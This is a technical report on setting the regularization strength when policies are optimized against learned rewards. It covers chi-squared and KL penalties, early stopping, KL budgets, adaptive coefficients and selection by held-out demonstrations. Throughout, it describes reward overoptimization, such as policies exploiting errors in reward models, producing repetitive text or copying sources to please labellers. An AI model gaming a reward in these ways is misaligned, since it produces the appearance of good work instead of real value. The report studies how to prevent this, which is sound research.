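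For the language model, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the learned reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The penalty used the chi-squared divergence without the square root. Training with this penalty beat the reference at five neighbouring coefficients covering a factor of 100, while training with a KL penalty did so at only two, covering a factor of about three. A wide safe range helps anyone who can't tune the coefficient, but this result comes from one small model and one pair of reward models.

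The formula is harder to apply in the main setting this report covers, where decisions come in sequences and nobody can run the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in sequential tasks. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step kept its actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The penalty therefore has to be on occupancy, which an offline team must estimate from logged data or a learned simulator. The theorem doesn't account for the error in that estimate.

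Even with exact estimates, the bound can be too pessimistic to be useful. For every correlation below 1, the paper constructs a case where a better policy exists but no policy has a lower bound above zero.

### Reward error and coverage

Huang and colleagues also argued for chi-squared over KL in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). Laidlaw and colleagues consider it the most relevant work to their own on alternatives to KL, and describe it as primarily theoretical, with an algorithm similar to DPO. If the penalty is on the divergence itself rather than its square root, a short derivation shows how the best coefficient depends on the reward error.

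Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward over the reference's choices, and let κ = 1 + χ². κ measures coverage: it is small if the reference often does what the new policy does, and large if it rarely does. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the learned reward misjudges a policy's average value by at most ε√κ. Now maximize the learned reward minus β·κ, and compare the result with some better policy whose coverage is κ°. The true value falls short of that policy's by at most

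β·κ° + ε·√κ° + ε²/(4β)

The first term is the loss caused by the penalty, and the last is the loss that remains despite it. The sum is smallest at β = ε/(2√κ°), where it equals 2ε√κ°.

So β should rise in proportion to the reward error and fall as the best policy gets further from the reference. For example, suppose ε = 0.5 and the best policy always picks an option that the reference picks 25% of the time. Then κ° is 4, β should be 0.125 and the shortfall is at most 2. If the reference picks that option 1% of the time, κ° is 100, β should be 0.025 and the shortfall could be 10. That bound is uninformative if rewards range from −5 to 5, because the shortfall can't exceed 10 anyway. Setting β ten times too large or too small triples the bound.

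A team would have to know both ε and κ°, and κ° depends on a policy it hasn't found. Maximizing the learned reward minus ε√κ requires only ε and gives the same guarantee of 2ε√κ° against every comparison policy at once, which is a good reason to accept the switch-like behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to best-of-n sampling, which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) studies. If no two outputs tie, the square root of the chi-squared divergence for best-of-n is (n−1)/√(2n−1), which grows roughly like √(n/2). The learned reward of the chosen output grows much more slowly, like √(2·log n) standard deviations if the rewards are normally distributed. If the learned reward has a standard deviation of 1 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the guaranteed gain peaks near n = 16. With an error of 0.1, it peaks near n = 100. These are worst-case numbers, and an error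 that is independent of the true reward would allow a much larger n.

### Stopping at a safe angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, control the distance by stopping optimization early. They treat a policy's occupancy measure as a vector with one entry for each state and action. The policy's return is the dot product of this vector with the reward, so optimizing a reward means moving the vector in the reward's direction. They remove from each reward the part that contributes the same amount to every policy's return, then define θ as the angle between what remains of the true and learned rewards. This angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

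Their rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in learned reward) / (distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ · ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of the projected learned reward. The left-hand side equals ‖r‖ times the cosine of the angle between the step and the learned reward. At first the optimizer can move straight along the learned reward, so the cosine is 1. Later it reaches the limits of what any policy can do in the environment and has to turn, and each turn makes the slope smaller.

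If θ is 30°, its sine is 0.5, so the optimizer stops once the slope is less than half of its maximum. At that point, the next step would be more than 60° from the learned reward. A true reward 30° away on the other side would be more than 90° from that step, so the step would lower it. Before this point, every reward within 30° of the learned one was still rising. If the slope decreases throughout training, the stopping point also maximizes the worst-case true reward over all rewards within that angle.

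(The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the other way round, so that the loop continues while the slope is small. The corollary that states the rule is consistent with the proof, and an implementation should follow it.)

Karwowski and colleagues' method, which uses an angle θ, is closely related to the coefficient from the correlation. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so √(1−ρ²) is a sine, and both methods accept a learned gain only if it exceeds that sine times the size of the reward times the distance moved. They measure distance differently. Chi-squared divides each change by how often the reference visits that state and action, so ρ needs to describe the error only where the reference goes. Karwowski and colleagues weight every state and action equally, so θ also has to account for errors where there is no data. In the clinician's bad world, ρ is near zero but θ is about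 160°, and no step away from the clinician would be safe.

To see how often such a rule is needed, the researchers generated gridworlds, random environments with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped environments. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to get learned rewards at various distances from the true one. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization continued. With a valid θ, the stopping rule prevented all of these falls.

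The rule also reduced reward by an average of between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment, with smaller losses when θ was small. About four cases in five had no fall to prevent, so in those the rule could only reduce reward. The paper concedes that stopping early can give less true reward than ordinary optimization, and recommends the method where avoiding a fall is essential. That might be true in a hospital, but a team that wants a good average result could well do better without the method.

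The guarantee disappears if θ is too small. Suppose a team assumes 20° when the real angle is 40°. The optimizer continues until its steps are 70° from the learned reward, but the true reward may start falling once they pass 50°. According to the paper, in the worst case the policy may end up as bad as one trained with no stopping rule. Too large a θ is safe but gives up possible improvement, and the same is true of a training path whose slope doesn't fall steadily.

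Karwowski and colleagues also derive a penalty that gives the best worst-case policy overall, whereas early stopping gives only the best one on a single training path. The occupancy vector is split into a part along the learned reward and a part perpendicular to it, and the penalty is tan θ times the length of the perpendicular part. This multiplier is 0.58 at 30° and 1.73 at 60°.

Both versions require occupancy measures, which the researchers could compute because they knew the dynamics of their small environments. For larger environments, they suggest trial runs or an approximate solution. An offline team can use only the approximate solution, with dynamics estimated from the log.

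### A budget from the number of comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a KL budget without any estimate of the error. In its model, there is a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p, and annotators have compared M pairs of responses. Measured in standard deviations of true reward, no policy can then gain more than

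√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by about √(2·log m), which explains both terms. A budget of K nats is enough to pick the best of about e^K responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p are relevant to the prompt. The smaller of these two response counts limits the gain, so the paper advises letting K grow like log(pM).

The paper also constructs a policy that gains nearly as much. The policy ranks a set of responses by comparing every pair, so M comparisons can rank only about √(2M) responses, and log(p√(2M)) replaces log(1 + 2pM). With p = 1, the two budgets differ by a factor of about two and the corresponding gains by about √2. Both factors are larger when p is small.

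| Comparisons M | p | Budget from the construction (nats) | log(pM) | Budget from the upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| 600 | 0.01 | too few comparisons | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 300,000 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 |

The value of p is unknown. The paper calls it a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another, and doesn't estimate it. For 300,000 comparisons, the defensible budgets in the table run from 2 to 13 nats, which is too wide a range to choose a budget from. The formula may be more useful for adjusting a budget that already works, because under the paper's advice, ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats whatever p is.

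The theory also does not support the advice's warning that a larger budget risks overoptimization. Its learned reward is the average true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing it harder never lowers the expected true reward. In the model, budget beyond log(pM) is therefore useless but harmless. The warning comes from experiments such as Gao and colleagues', where the best budget depended on the size of the reward model. The formula gives the same K for small and large reward models. It also gives the same K for clean labels as for the paper's noisy ones, a third of which differed from the clean labels.

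The model also assumes that the reference policy's choice among relevant responses doesn't depend on their quality. This fits demonstrations badly, because a demonstrator worth imitating knows something about quality, and a reward learned from demonstrations has no M in this sense.

The paper's experiments don't test this budget, because the researchers picked n for each reward model by gold reward. They tried n only up to 8,192, a distance of about 8 nats. The 12.6 nats advised for the largest dataset would take about 815,000 samples per prompt. The 6.4 nats advised for the smallest dataset would take only about 1,600, but the paper doesn't report results for a policy chosen by the formula.

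### Estimating the error from demonstrations

To use ρ, θ or ε, a team needs a value for it. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on ρ from prediction error. If the learned reward's mean squared error under the reference is at most a share s of the true reward's variance, then ρ is at least 1 − s. Without one step that loosens the bound, their proof gives the stronger bound √(1−s). The coefficient then becomes σ√s, which is 0.32σ for an error of 10% of the variance and 0.1σ for an error of 1%.

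We still need a value for s. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove how fast its statistical part shrinks in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning when rewards are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Earlier guarantees for how well the fitted reward explains the expert shrank only like 1/√n. Earlier results on recovering the weights also assumed that the data cover every state, which the new result does not require. A matching lower bound shows that the rate can't be improved, up to logarithmic factors, when the environment is deterministic and the model is correct.

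Their measure of error is close to the one the coefficient requires. It weights each direction of error by the curvature of the fitting loss, so directions that the demonstrations barely constrain get little weight. For a one-step choice, it equals the variance of the reward error over the best-fitting policy's choices, divided by the temperature α. So s would fall as 1/n and λ as 1/√n. If 100 trajectories gave s = 4% and λ = 0.2σ, then 400 would give 1% and 0.1σ.

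The rate describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it omits the constant needed to calculate the error for a particular dataset. A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns the distance to the best-fitting reward, which may not be the true one. The proof allows for demonstrators who don't choose as the maximum-entropy model assumes, and in that case the fitted reward converges to the wrong answer at the same fast rate. If the best-fitting reward differs from the true reward by 4% of the variance, λ should never go below 0.2σ, however large n becomes, and this limit can't be determined from the error rate.

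Splitting the demonstrations in half and fitting a reward to each half would have the same weakness. The gap between the two fits indicates the sampling error, and therefore the missing constant. But it misses errors that the fits share, because both fits rely on the same assumption about how the demonstrator chooses and extrapolate in the same way to treatments the clinician rarely gives.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest that one might estimate θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, but this has the same problem. They also suggest estimating it directly with an expensive source of true reward, such as expert judgement. This could work for ρ and ε too, but it requires trusted labels, and a team that has those no longer depends on demonstrations alone.

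## Divergence budgets, default coefficients and stopping rules

Some well-known training recipes set a distance from the reference and have the training code adjust β to reach it. Others use a small fixed coefficient that has worked before, or drop the penalty and limit the length of training. None of them calculates β from an assumed error. These approaches are easier than estimating ρ or θ, but someone still has to choose a number, usually by evaluating trained policies.

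### Steering β towards a target distance

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize articles. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, which made the runs hard to compare. So for some experiments they chose a target distance K and adjusted β during training to reach it.

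At each step, the code estimates the current KL from responses the policy has just produced. It then calculates how far this is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2:

e_t = clip((KL_t − K)/K, −0.2, 0.2)

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, β is 0.1 and the measured KL is 7.5. The relative error is 0.25, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the next measurement is 6.9 nats, the error is 0.15 and β rises to 0.102 × 1.015 = 0.1035. β rises while KL is above the target and falls while KL is below it, so it settles only when KL matches the target.

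Because of the clip, β never changes by more than 2% per step, and doubling it takes at least 35 steps. Training starts with the policy at the reference, where KL is zero, so β falls by 2% at every step until the policy reaches the target distance. If that takes 100 steps, β drops from 0.1 to 0.013, and the policy can then overshoot the target by a wide margin before β recovers.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run that may have gone this way. The run used the reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) with an adaptive KL coefficient that started at 0.05. Reward began to drop midway through training. The paper attributes the drop to the policy moving so far from the original that the KL term dominated. The reported reward came from the same reward model used for training, so the run doesn't show what happened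 to the true reward.

### Solving for β by bisection

A program can also search for the right β directly. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a language model on a single hard problem, such as writing faster GPU code. At each step the model makes a batch of attempts, and the training update weights each attempt in proportion to exp(r/β). (The paper uses β for what is 1/β here.) The team found a constant value hard to set because strong weighting made training unstable early on, while weak weighting left almost no signal later, when improvements were small.

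They instead fix the KL divergence between these weights and equal weights at ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Putting equal weight on half the batch and none on the other half would use exactly this budget. KL increases with 1/β, so the program can find the value that meets the budget by bisection, repeatedly trying the midpoint of a range and keeping the half that contains the answer.

For example, take four attempts with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

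| 1/β | KL from equal weights (nats) | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | go higher |
| 2 | 0.93 | go lower |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | go lower |
| 1.25 | 0.59 | go higher |
| 1.45 | 0.69 | stop |

At 1/β = 1.45, the best attempt gets 77% of the weight and the others get 18%, 4% and 1%.

This budget applies to each update separately, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient to restrain the total distance from the starting model.

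The same search can enforce a total budget if the samples come from the reference, but only a small one, because weights on N samples can't be more than ln N from equal. A batch of 64 allows at most 4.2 nats, and a budget of 10 nats needs over 22,000 samples. When there are only a few options, as in the clinician's choice of treatment, the program can use the reference's probabilities directly and needs no samples. There is even a formula if the learned reward is normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation σ:

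β = σ/√(2K)

This gives 0.29σ for a budget of 6 nats and 0.22σ for 10.

### What a budget leaves open

A divergence budget removes the problem of reward scale and most of the variation between seeds, but we still have to choose how much divergence to allow. In the clinician example, β values of 5, 2 and 1 correspond to budgets of 0.012, 0.14 and 1.44 nats. The largest budget, like the smallest β, is the best of the three if treatment C is worth 5 and the worst if it is worth −5.

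Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, but didn't derive these numbers. People preferred the trained models' continuations to the original model's 86% and 88% of the time. This is good evidence that the targets were usable, but people didn't compare models trained with different targets, so 3 or 20 nats might have been better.

They also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style. The best KL target therefore depended on qualities that the learned reward didn't measure. A reward learned from demonstrations can have the same gap if its features don't capture some of the demonstrator's good habits.

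Copying a KL target from another project is risky even when the tasks look similar, because KL adds up over the tokens in a response. The story continuations were 24 tokens long, so a budget of 10 nats came to about 0.42 nats per token. The same budget would allow only 0.02 nats per token over a 500-token answer.

An offline team may also have trouble measuring the distance. The controller needs samples from the current policy, which are easy to generate for a language model. When the policy makes one decision per patient, the team can average the KL over recorded patients. But in a task with many steps, the KL between whole trajectories depends on the states that the new policy would reach. If the team averages over logged states instead, it measures the KL only in states the demonstrator visited, and may miss larger departures elsewhere, like those of the insulin policy in Laidlaw and colleagues'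 simulator. Without a simulator, a team could not confirm that such a policy was within its budget.

### Where the default coefficients came from

The best-documented default comes from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained policies with different values of the coefficient β and had people rate the responses. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The team used 0.02 for its policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all trained against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and chose the final checkpoints by human rating.

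This was a sensible way to tune β, but it relied on running every candidate and having people score the results, neither of which is available in offline inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who copies 0.02 applies the result of that evaluation to a different reward model, whose scores may be on a different scale.

Human ratings can also share the learned reward's mistakes. In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues fixed the coefficient β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The researchers concluded that labellers may have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had learned from the same labellers. If they had also judged a sweep of β, their ratings could have favoured a policy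 that copied even more.

A sweep can also miss the best remedy. Ouyang and colleagues found that training made their models worse on several public language benchmarks, and tested whether a stronger penalty would prevent this. Raising β to 2, a hundred times the default, didn't fully fix the problem and caused a large drop in learned reward. Mixing some of the original training text into the updates worked. Even a selection procedure with zero regret over the β values they tried would have picked a policy that still had the problem.

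Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge outputs from the policies in their direct preference optimization sweep. This is easier to arrange than human evaluation, but it still requires sampling from every policy and trusting GPT-4's judgments.

*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a cruder test. It searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 with an adaptive controller, then discarded every run that finished more than 20 nats from the original model because, in the researchers' experience, such runs tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text. An offline team could apply such a cutoff without the true reward, but choosing the 20-nat threshold required someone to read outputs from earlier runs.

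By 2026, practice had shifted from adaptive control toward small fixed coefficients. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert reports that TRL, a popular open-source training library, has deleted its adaptive controller, and that the open-instruct code uses a fixed β of 0.05. The lecture doesn't describe a sweep used to choose that value.

### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

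Many recent recipes have no KL penalty, mainly those for tasks where a program can check the result, such as a math problem with a known answer. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models among those trained without one. His group tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group set β to zero.

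That decision was reasonable because the reward was close to the true one. Such tasks also don't require a large departure from the reference. If the reference answers a question correctly with probability p, the closest policy that is always correct is the reference restricted to its correct answers. Its KL from the reference is log(1/p), which is 0.7 nats for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. Even at β close to zero, the KL of the ideal tilted policy doesn't exceed log(1/p).

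Actual training can go further, but it seems to stay fairly close to the starting policy. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues which found that, among solutions with equally high reward, training on a policy's own samples favours those near the starting policy. He argues that the main instability in long agent tasks now comes from drift between the policy being updated and the slightly older or numerically different copy that generated the training samples. Newer methods therefore limit that gap instead of the distance from the reference.

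None of this supports setting β = 0 for a reward learned from demonstrations. In the clinician example, a policy trained without a penalty always chooses treatment C, whatever C's true reward is.

### A penalty or an early stop

Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT policies received poor ratings at β = 0, which suggests that a penalty is essential when the reward is learned, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than early stopping. The two results may be compatible, because Ouyang and colleagues trained all their policies for the same number of episodes, so the unpenalized ones presumably ended up further from the reference. Those policies might have earned good ratings with less training, but the reported sweep doesn't compare policies at equal distances from the reference.

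Gao and colleagues compared training with and without the KL penalty at equal KL, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold score, which widened the gap between the two, so they left it out of their other experiments.

Their results are limited by their caveat about hyperparameters and by the use of only one algorithm, PPO. PPO itself discourages large changes at each update, which slows the growth of KL even at β = 0. They say they don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. They therefore compared two kinds of restraint, and an algorithm without PPO's built-in limit might benefit more from a penalty.

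If the result holds, early stopping needs fewer training runs than a sweep over β. The sweep needs a separate run for each value, while one unpenalized run, saved at intervals, provides candidates at many distances. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in these runs, so stopping 20% too late would mean about 44% more KL.

Even when candidate policies take little compute to produce, the team still has to choose among them, and the learned reward can't show where the true reward peaks. Lambert says practitioners watch the KL curve during training, and that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Watching the curve can catch a run that has failed outright, but the KL of a policy slightly past the peak will look normal.

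### Coefficients that adapt to the batch or the question

Some methods change β from one batch or one question to the next. Whether this helps when the true reward is hidden depends on the signal they use to adjust β.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for checkable mathematics problems, adapts the effective regularization strength to each question while β stays fixed. It samples several answers to a question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Dividing the reward by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β = 0.05 acts like 0.025 on a question that the policy gets right half the time, and like 0.007 on one that it gets right 2% of the time.

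This approach uses the spread of the rewards, which can also be measured for a learned reward. Dividing by the standard deviation solves the scale problem, but it may be unhelpful when a reward model gives nearly identical scores to every response. The differences between those scores may be mostly noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies that noise and weakens the penalty relative to the reward when the reward is least informative.

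*EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO by multiplying β by a factor that rises with the share of correct answers in the batch. The penalty is therefore weakest when the policy is failing and has little to gain from staying near the reference. On one competition set, the share of problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 63.33% to 76.67%, or four more problems out of 30. The average gain over six benchmarks was 2.66 points. The method also changed which questions the model practised on, so these gains don't show how much adjusting β contributed.

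The signal in *EXPO* comes from a program that has the correct answers, so the method assumes access to the true reward. With a learned reward instead, the penalty would tighten whenever scores were high, whether the policy had improved or was exploiting an error in the reward. That might be a useful precaution, but the factor only scales a base value of β, which the team would still have to choose.

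β-DPO, a 2024 variant of direct preference optimization, uses a signal that an offline team does have. It sets β for each batch of preference pairs according to the average gap in implied reward between the preferred and rejected responses, with a larger gap giving a larger β. The gap comes from the policy in training and its reference, so calculating it takes no outside judge. For the same reason, it can't reveal an error that the policy has already learned. It also says little about responses that appear in none of the pairs, which is where the learned reward is most likely to be wrong. Here too there is a base value to choose.

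### Whether a budget carries over

A borrowed budget would be useful if the best distance stayed about the same across projects. Gao and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Their two sizes of policy had almost the same best KL, and the pattern was similar whether the reward model had 12 million or 3 billion parameters. The larger policy reached a lower KL in the same number of steps, so a limit in nats would have carried over better than a limit on steps. They also mention visually similar results in a second environment, where a model answers questions by browsing the web.

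However, the peak did move with the size of the reward model, and the log(pM) rule would also move it with the amount of preference data. A budget also applies only while the reward model stays fixed. Suppose a team refits the reward model on fresh labels k times during training. If a and b stay the same in each round and the distances d = √K add up, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that the best total d is k times larger. They present this as an analysis under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

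Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same ln 2 budget per update on problems in mathematics, programming and biology, with rewards on very different scales. But their coefficient for staying near the original model was 0.1 in most applications and 0.01 for algorithm contests. Differences in reward scale can't explain this, because their weighting already removes them. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, one of four tasks also needed a much smaller coefficient than the others, relative to the spread of the learned reward.

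Ouyang and colleagues report that one setting for the amount of original training text worked well for models with 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. They also used one β across those sizes, but report no similar check for it. A direct test would pick a budget in one setting and measure the selection regret from using it in another, but none of these studies did this.

The reinforcement-learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, R = d(a − b·log d), gives an estimate of how much gain a policy would lose from a poorly matched budget. On this curve, the share of the best gain that a policy keeps depends only on the ratio of its budget to the best budget, not on a or b.

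| Budget, relative to the best | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 60% |
| 1/4 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 16 | −155% |

The figures for small budgets are probably too generous, since the formula is unreliable close to the reference. Still, a budget that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction loses less than 10% of the gain, so a borrowed budget doesn't have to be very accurate. Large overestimates are much worse than large underestimates. A budget 7.4 times too large loses the entire gain, while one 7.4 times too small keeps about 74% of it.

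## Selecting by held-out demonstrations

A team that has demonstrations can use some of them to choose the regularization strength β, instead of borrowing a budget that ignores its data. As in supervised learning, the team holds out part of the demonstrations, usually whole trajectories or whole patients, because neighbouring steps are too alike for a fair test. It fits the reward and the reference policy to the rest, trains a policy at each value of β, and keeps the policy that best predicts the held-out actions. The usual score is the held-out log-likelihood, the average log-probability that a policy gives to the demonstrator's actions.

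Comparing policies on held-out demonstrations requires neither the true reward nor trial runs. The probability of a recorded trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate, so they do not affect the comparison. The team only has to look up each policy's action probabilities in the recorded states.

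### Why the demonstrator gets the top score

Write E_E for an average over the demonstrator's choices. The expected held-out score of a policy π is then

E_E[log π] = E_E[log π_E] − KL(π_E ‖ π)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 and so

−KL(π_E ‖ π) = E_E[log(π/π_E)] ≤ E_E[π/π_E − 1] ≤ 0

By Gibbs' inequality, no policy π can have a higher expected score than the demonstrator's policy π_E, and π matches that score only when it equals π_E. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same identity for whole trajectories, where a fitted policy's excess log-loss is its KL distance from the demonstrator minus the smallest such distance that any policy in the chosen class achieves.

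The true reward does not appear in the identity. If a policy cuts the probability of each action the demonstrator takes by 10% and moves that probability to an action the demonstrator never takes, its score falls by 0.105 nats per decision, whether the new action is beneficial or harmful.

The demonstrator who picks the first of two options 80% of the time shows the effect on β. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second. As before, the learned reward is the exact fit with α = 1, and the demonstrator is the reference.

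| β | Probability of first | Expected held-out score (nats) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| no departure allowed | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.62 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | −0.85 | 0.985 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | −1.39 | 0.999 |

The held-out score falls at every step while the true value rises. More data only increases confidence in the wrong choice. About 90 held-out decisions are enough for the unchanged demonstrator to score two standard errors higher than β = 1.

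### What the test can correct

Held-out demonstrations are more useful when the reference is a poor clone. Suppose cloning gave odds of 2 to 1 for the first option instead of the demonstrator's 4 to 1, while the learned reward is correct. At β = 2, the tilt restores the odds to 4 to 1, and the expected score rises from −0.544 to −0.500. At β = 1, the odds overshoot to 8 to 1 and the score drops to −0.534. Selecting by this score would rightly reject the clone, but it would also reject β = 1, which earns more reward than the demonstrator.

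For one-step choices, differentiating the score of the tilted policy shows where it stops:

d E_E[log π_β] / d(1/β) = E_E[r] − E_π_β[r]

The score peaks when the optimized policy earns the same average learned reward as the demonstrator. It has only one peak because its second derivative is minus the variance of the learned reward. Any smaller β gives a policy that earns more learned reward than the demonstrator, but held-out demonstrations can't show whether that policy is actually better.

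In the clinician example, the reference already matches the clinician, so the test selects no departure from it whether treatment C is worth 5 or −5. Relative to the best of the strengths considered there, the regret is 2.09 if C is worth 5 and zero if it is worth −5. A team could loosen the rule by accepting the smallest β whose score is within some tolerance of the best. With the 80/20 demonstrator, a tolerance of 0.12 nats would allow β = 1. But this tolerance is a divergence budget with the two policies in the opposite order, and the team still has to choose its size.

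How much this limitation matters depends on the aim. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes the ultimate objective of inverse reinforcement learning as matching the expert's performance. A test that doesn't measure improvement over the demonstrator is reasonable for that goal, but a hospital that wants to improve on its clinicians needs a different test.

Even when the goal is only to match the demonstrator, a good held-out score may guarantee little in long tasks. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between the policy's expected return and the demonstrator's to √(KL/2), where KL is measured over the whole trajectory. A KL of 0.02 nats limits the gap to 0.1, but an error of 0.001 nats at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 1 nat, which raises the limit to 0.71. The team can't calculate even this limit from the held-out score, because the score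 combines the KL with the demonstrator's randomness, which is unknown.

### Which imitation measures picked well

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) report the largest test of such procedures in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*. They trained policies in nine simulated control tasks: five locomotion tasks from OpenAI Gym and four manipulation tasks from the Adroit suite, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Each policy learned from 11 demonstrated trajectories in Gym or 20 in Adroit, and they held out another five.

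The study tested behavioural cloning and two other algorithms. Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the policy when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) rewards a policy for keeping its states and actions close to the demonstrated ones. For each algorithm and task, the researchers trained 100 random configurations with five seeds each, for a total of 13,500 agents. They then simulated 100 practitioners for each algorithm and task. Each practitioner drew 25 configurations and used a substitute for the hidden reward to pick one.

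| Measure | What it compares | Trial runs needed? | How well it picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | Squared difference from the demonstrator's actions in recorded states | No | Worse than state divergence, but at least 75% of the demonstrator's score in some cases |
| State divergence | Wasserstein distance between the states that policy and demonstrator visit | Yes | Best for all three algorithms |
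| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the policy's trajectories look to a network trained on the demonstrations | Yes | Good in Gym, weaker in Adroit |
| Learned return | Total learned reward | Yes | Poor, usually worse than action error |

Picking both the algorithm and its configuration by state divergence gave average returns close to the demonstrator's in both suites. That is encouraging for a team that lacks the true reward but can run its candidates. An offline team can't run them, so it can only measure action error, which doesn't account for where a policy's mistakes lead. A team relying on action error could easily have missed the harm done by the insulin policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulator. In principle, an offline team could compute state divergence in a simulator learned from the log, but then errors in the simulator would affect the choice.

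Action error also favours behavioural cloning, probably because cloning minimizes the same quantity. When Hussenot and colleagues used action error to choose among algorithms, the results resembled those of behavioural cloning even where another algorithm was better. The same bias could affect a sweep over β, since the reference is a clone.

Measures computed on the training demonstrations picked about as well as those computed on held-out ones, and the researchers suggest that training on everything might be better. They note, however, that most of their measures were not what the algorithms optimized. A held-out set remains the safer choice when training does optimize the measure, as with action error after cloning or log-likelihood in a sweep over β.

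The study's evidence about β is limited because its configurations varied the algorithms' settings in general rather than isolating regularization strength. The demonstrators were also highly skilled (in Gym, they were agents trained on the true reward), so resembling them was nearly the same as doing well. The study therefore couldn't reveal much about how much performance is lost by selecting for resemblance to the demonstrator. The researchers list suboptimal demonstrations among the harder cases that need new measures.

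### Choosing checkpoints by validation loss

The offline test did badly on human demonstrations, which are messier. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six algorithms for training robot arms on demonstrations from people who controlled them remotely. They used five simulated tasks and three real ones. In simulation, they tested checkpoints saved throughout training, with 50 trial runs each, so they knew which one an offline rule should have picked.

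The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% lower, in relative terms, than that of the best checkpoint. The last checkpoint's shortfall was in the same range.

Part of this gap is probably luck. For policies that observe object positions directly, each run had 40 tested checkpoints. If all 40 had a true success rate of 50%, the highest score over 50 independent trials would be about 65%, and a typical checkpoint would look 23% worse than the top scorer. Noise could explain the small losses, but not the losses near 100%, where the selected policy almost never succeeded.

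These results concern the length of training, not β, and the policies tested included cloned ones. By Gibbs' inequality, held-out likelihood should be good at correcting a bad fit, so the ceiling at the demonstrator can't be the whole problem. Mandlekar and colleagues note that the training loss is only a substitute for task success, which can change a lot from one epoch to the next. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* suggests that another cause is the policy's own movements, which take it into situations unlike those in the human data. An average over steps also gives no more weight to the moment when the gripper closes than to any step of the long approach before it.

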